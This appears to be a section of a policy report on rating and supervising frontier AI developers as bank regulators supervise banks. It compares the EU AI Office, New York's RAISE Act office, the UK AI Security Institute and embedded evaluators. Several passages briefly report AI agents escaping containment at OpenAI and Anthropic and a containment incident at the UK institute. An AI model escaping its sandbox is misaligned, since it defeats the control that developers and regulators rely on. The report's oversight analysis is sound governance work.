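### Staff and secure access

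Governments do not yet employ supervisors for AI developers on the scale they do for banks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, May 2026) describes the European Commission's unit for the most capable models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. It cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

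New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement its law, some of it for computer systems, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If half of the budget went to staff at $200,000 each, the state could employ 26 people, not many more than the Federal Reserve once assigned to a single large bank group.

Governments are often unwilling to match the salaries that developers pay. Wills thinks they can still attract talented people by offering them the chance to serve the public and make real decisions. Governments could also charge developers fees, as financial regulators charge banks. The UK government has built a capable testing team at its AI Security Institute, although the institute's containment incident in July shows that skilled officials can still make dangerous mistakes.

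To limit the risk of theft, an agency's staff should examine models on the developers' premises and take no copies. They would rarely need to see training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. An agency that lacks staff should begin with the few most dangerous activities at each developer rather than wait until it can examine everything.

### Whether principles should become rules

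Schuett and colleagues agree that regulators need wide discretion now, but expect them to need less later. They recommend that legislators start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build expertise. As good practices emerged, the regime would probably move towards specific rules. Under a scoring system, by contrast, officials could keep relying on their own judgement indefinitely.

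The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Their incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging practices than at prescribing them.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

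If any of these is wrong, the paper says, more rules might be better from the start.

The incidents of 2026 support most of the list but complicate the point about invention. Developers may well be best placed to invent new safety practices, but regulators don't have to wait for those inventions before requiring simple checks that already exist.

Regulation can also move from rules to principles. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later became more principle-based. They would accept a similar path for AI if adequate safety measures already existed and legislators could describe them, but in 2024 they did not think these conditions were generally met.

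Rules could replace judgement one control at a time. Deadlines for reporting incidents are already specific, and a rule could also require every developer to name the people who may halt a test. Schuett and colleagues would make requirements to prevent misuse more general, because the best techniques keep changing. A standard could specify how well a model must resist attempts to get round its safeguards without prescribing which safeguards to use.

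Each new rule would leave supervisors with one less thing to judge from scratch. But compliance should not automatically earn a good control rating, because a developer could follow a rule written for last year's models and still have inadequate protection for this year's. Business risk will be harder to reduce to rules because it can change with every model, so the control half of the framework will probably come to rely on fixed rules sooner.

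### Who could do the scoring now

Several bodies already have some of what a supervisor would need. None has announced a scheme that rates business risk and control risk separately.

| Body | Information | Discretion | Rating | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Commission** | Can demand documents and access to models | Wide | None | Can require fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |
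| **New York's AI office** | Receives regular risk assessments and incident reports | Can make rules | Will assess large developers and report yearly | The attorney general can seek fines in court |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Tests models with developers' consent | Can choose what to study, within what developers allow | None | Can advise and publish |
| **Evaluators inside developers** | Have promised access like an employee's | Depends on their contracts | None | Can warn, but not stop anything |

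#### The European Commission

The Commission has the strongest powers. Its AI Office oversees general-purpose models directly (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026) and could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for them on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph, the office can escalate from demanding documents to evaluating a model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and then to requiring the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. A developer may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

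The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For withholding information or access it is 1% or €7.5 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet.

So far, the Commission has mostly requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, covered how they complied with copyright law. Copyright is a legitimate concern, but it could take up much of a small office's time. A supervisor of catastrophic risk would need staff who could not be reassigned to copyright work.

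In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Developers' reports are not enough in that situation, so the office would have to use its power to investigate directly.

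The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings but might wait until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

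The Commission's authority over unreleased models is also uncertain. Some lawyers think that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the office would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Under that reading, the office could act only after containment had failed. KultureGeek points to a broader basis in Article 55 of the act, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing their most capable models. If that duty covers internal tests, the Commission could examine providers' controls before a failure. The planned proceedings may help settle the question.

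The Commission does vary its attention between developers. Christoph notes that it promises to place more trust in companies that signed its code of practice and to send more requests for information to those that did not, such as Meta. But a signature is a poor measure of danger, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. The Commission could probably start rating developers internally without a new law, because a rating would only help it decide where to use powers it already has.

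#### New York

New York's new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The department's staff already examine banks and insurers, which could make the financial framework easier for the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to adopt than it would be elsewhere.

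The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must register with DIGIT and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, currently every quarter. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that California allows 15 days. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that members of the public can also report suspected incidents, and that developers will help pay for DIGIT.

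The quarterly summaries would be especially useful for rating business risk, since they cover models that no customer has seen, but each developer writes its own. DIGIT will work with a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems independently and help review developers' safety frameworks. The centre could provide a second opinion on the summaries if developers give it enough access.

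New York's weakness is in how it can respond to the risks developers report. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* explains that the attorney general can sue large developers for failing to report or making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that truthfully reported a severe risk might face no penalty under those provisions. To act as a bank supervisor would, DIGIT would need the power to order fixes or delay a launch, and it would need more experts. Its first full-time hire, in September 2026, was a deputy director who had been a compliance executive at a technology company.

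#### The United Kingdom

The British position is almost the reverse of the EU's. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, the Commission was still discussing access to Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, after four or five meetings, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The institute has expertise that the Commission needs, but it relies on developers to give it access to their models.

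In December 2024 the government was preparing a frontier AI bill. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommended making the institute more independent of ministers, but left open whether the institute or a separate regulator should enforce the law. It also suggested that Britain rely on credible foreign regulators where possible but keep the power to act directly in an emergency.

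No bill has followed. The government's AI update of September 2026 did not list one, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for a comprehensive law and a single regulator. Until a bill becomes law, the institute could form a well-informed view of a model's business risk, but it could not demand the internal records needed to rate the developer's controls or require the developer to fix those controls.

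#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. Such evaluators could see more from day to day than most public officials. Anthropic compared the idea to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three features of bank supervision that it lacks: a bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay after a disagreement, the supervisor has a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately stop the bank from doing something.

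The paper proposes to provide these through contracts. Developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. Evaluators would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a deadline at each step. They could halt any action on a short published list, such as training above a certain amount of compute, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents work outside a sealed environment.

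There is a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed. Legislation later replaced much of this work. But the comparison is imperfect, because banks in a clearing house had a direct interest in whether the other members could pay them, whereas an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has to stop. A developer that dislikes a decision may also try to leave the agreement.

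Legal powers do not guarantee effective supervision. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. For now, the most useful addition to evaluators' contracts might be a right to take serious concerns directly to a public authority. The Commission could then act on evidence it would otherwise have learned about much later or from the press.

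### What transfers

These parts of the financial framework transfer as they are:

- Separate judgements of how dangerous an activity is and how well the company controls it.
- Ratings of risk to the public purposes set by law, whatever the effect on shareholders.
- The developer's responsibility for work it outsources.
- Comparisons of several companies on the same subject, and independent second ratings.

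These transfer once supervisors change them:

- **Business risk ratings** need an absolute scale, with severity described separately for each kind of harm.
- **Control ratings** should lapse when a more capable model arrives, until someone retests the controls.
- **Missing evidence** should earn the worst score, instead of a medium-high one.
- **Combined scores** should give way to matched thresholds for each hazard and its controls.
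- **Reliance on internal audit** should shrink as the possible harm grows.
- **Examination timetables** should follow training runs and new internal uses as well as the calendar.
- **Set responses** should include a fast order to stop and restrictions on the whole sector.

These do not transfer:

- Sorting thousands of firms by size to decide which ones to examine.
- Capital and earnings as an offset to risk.
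- Probability curves based on records of past defaults.
- Stages defined by how many years a firm has left before it fails.
- Sale to a healthier competitor as a remedy for dangerous models.
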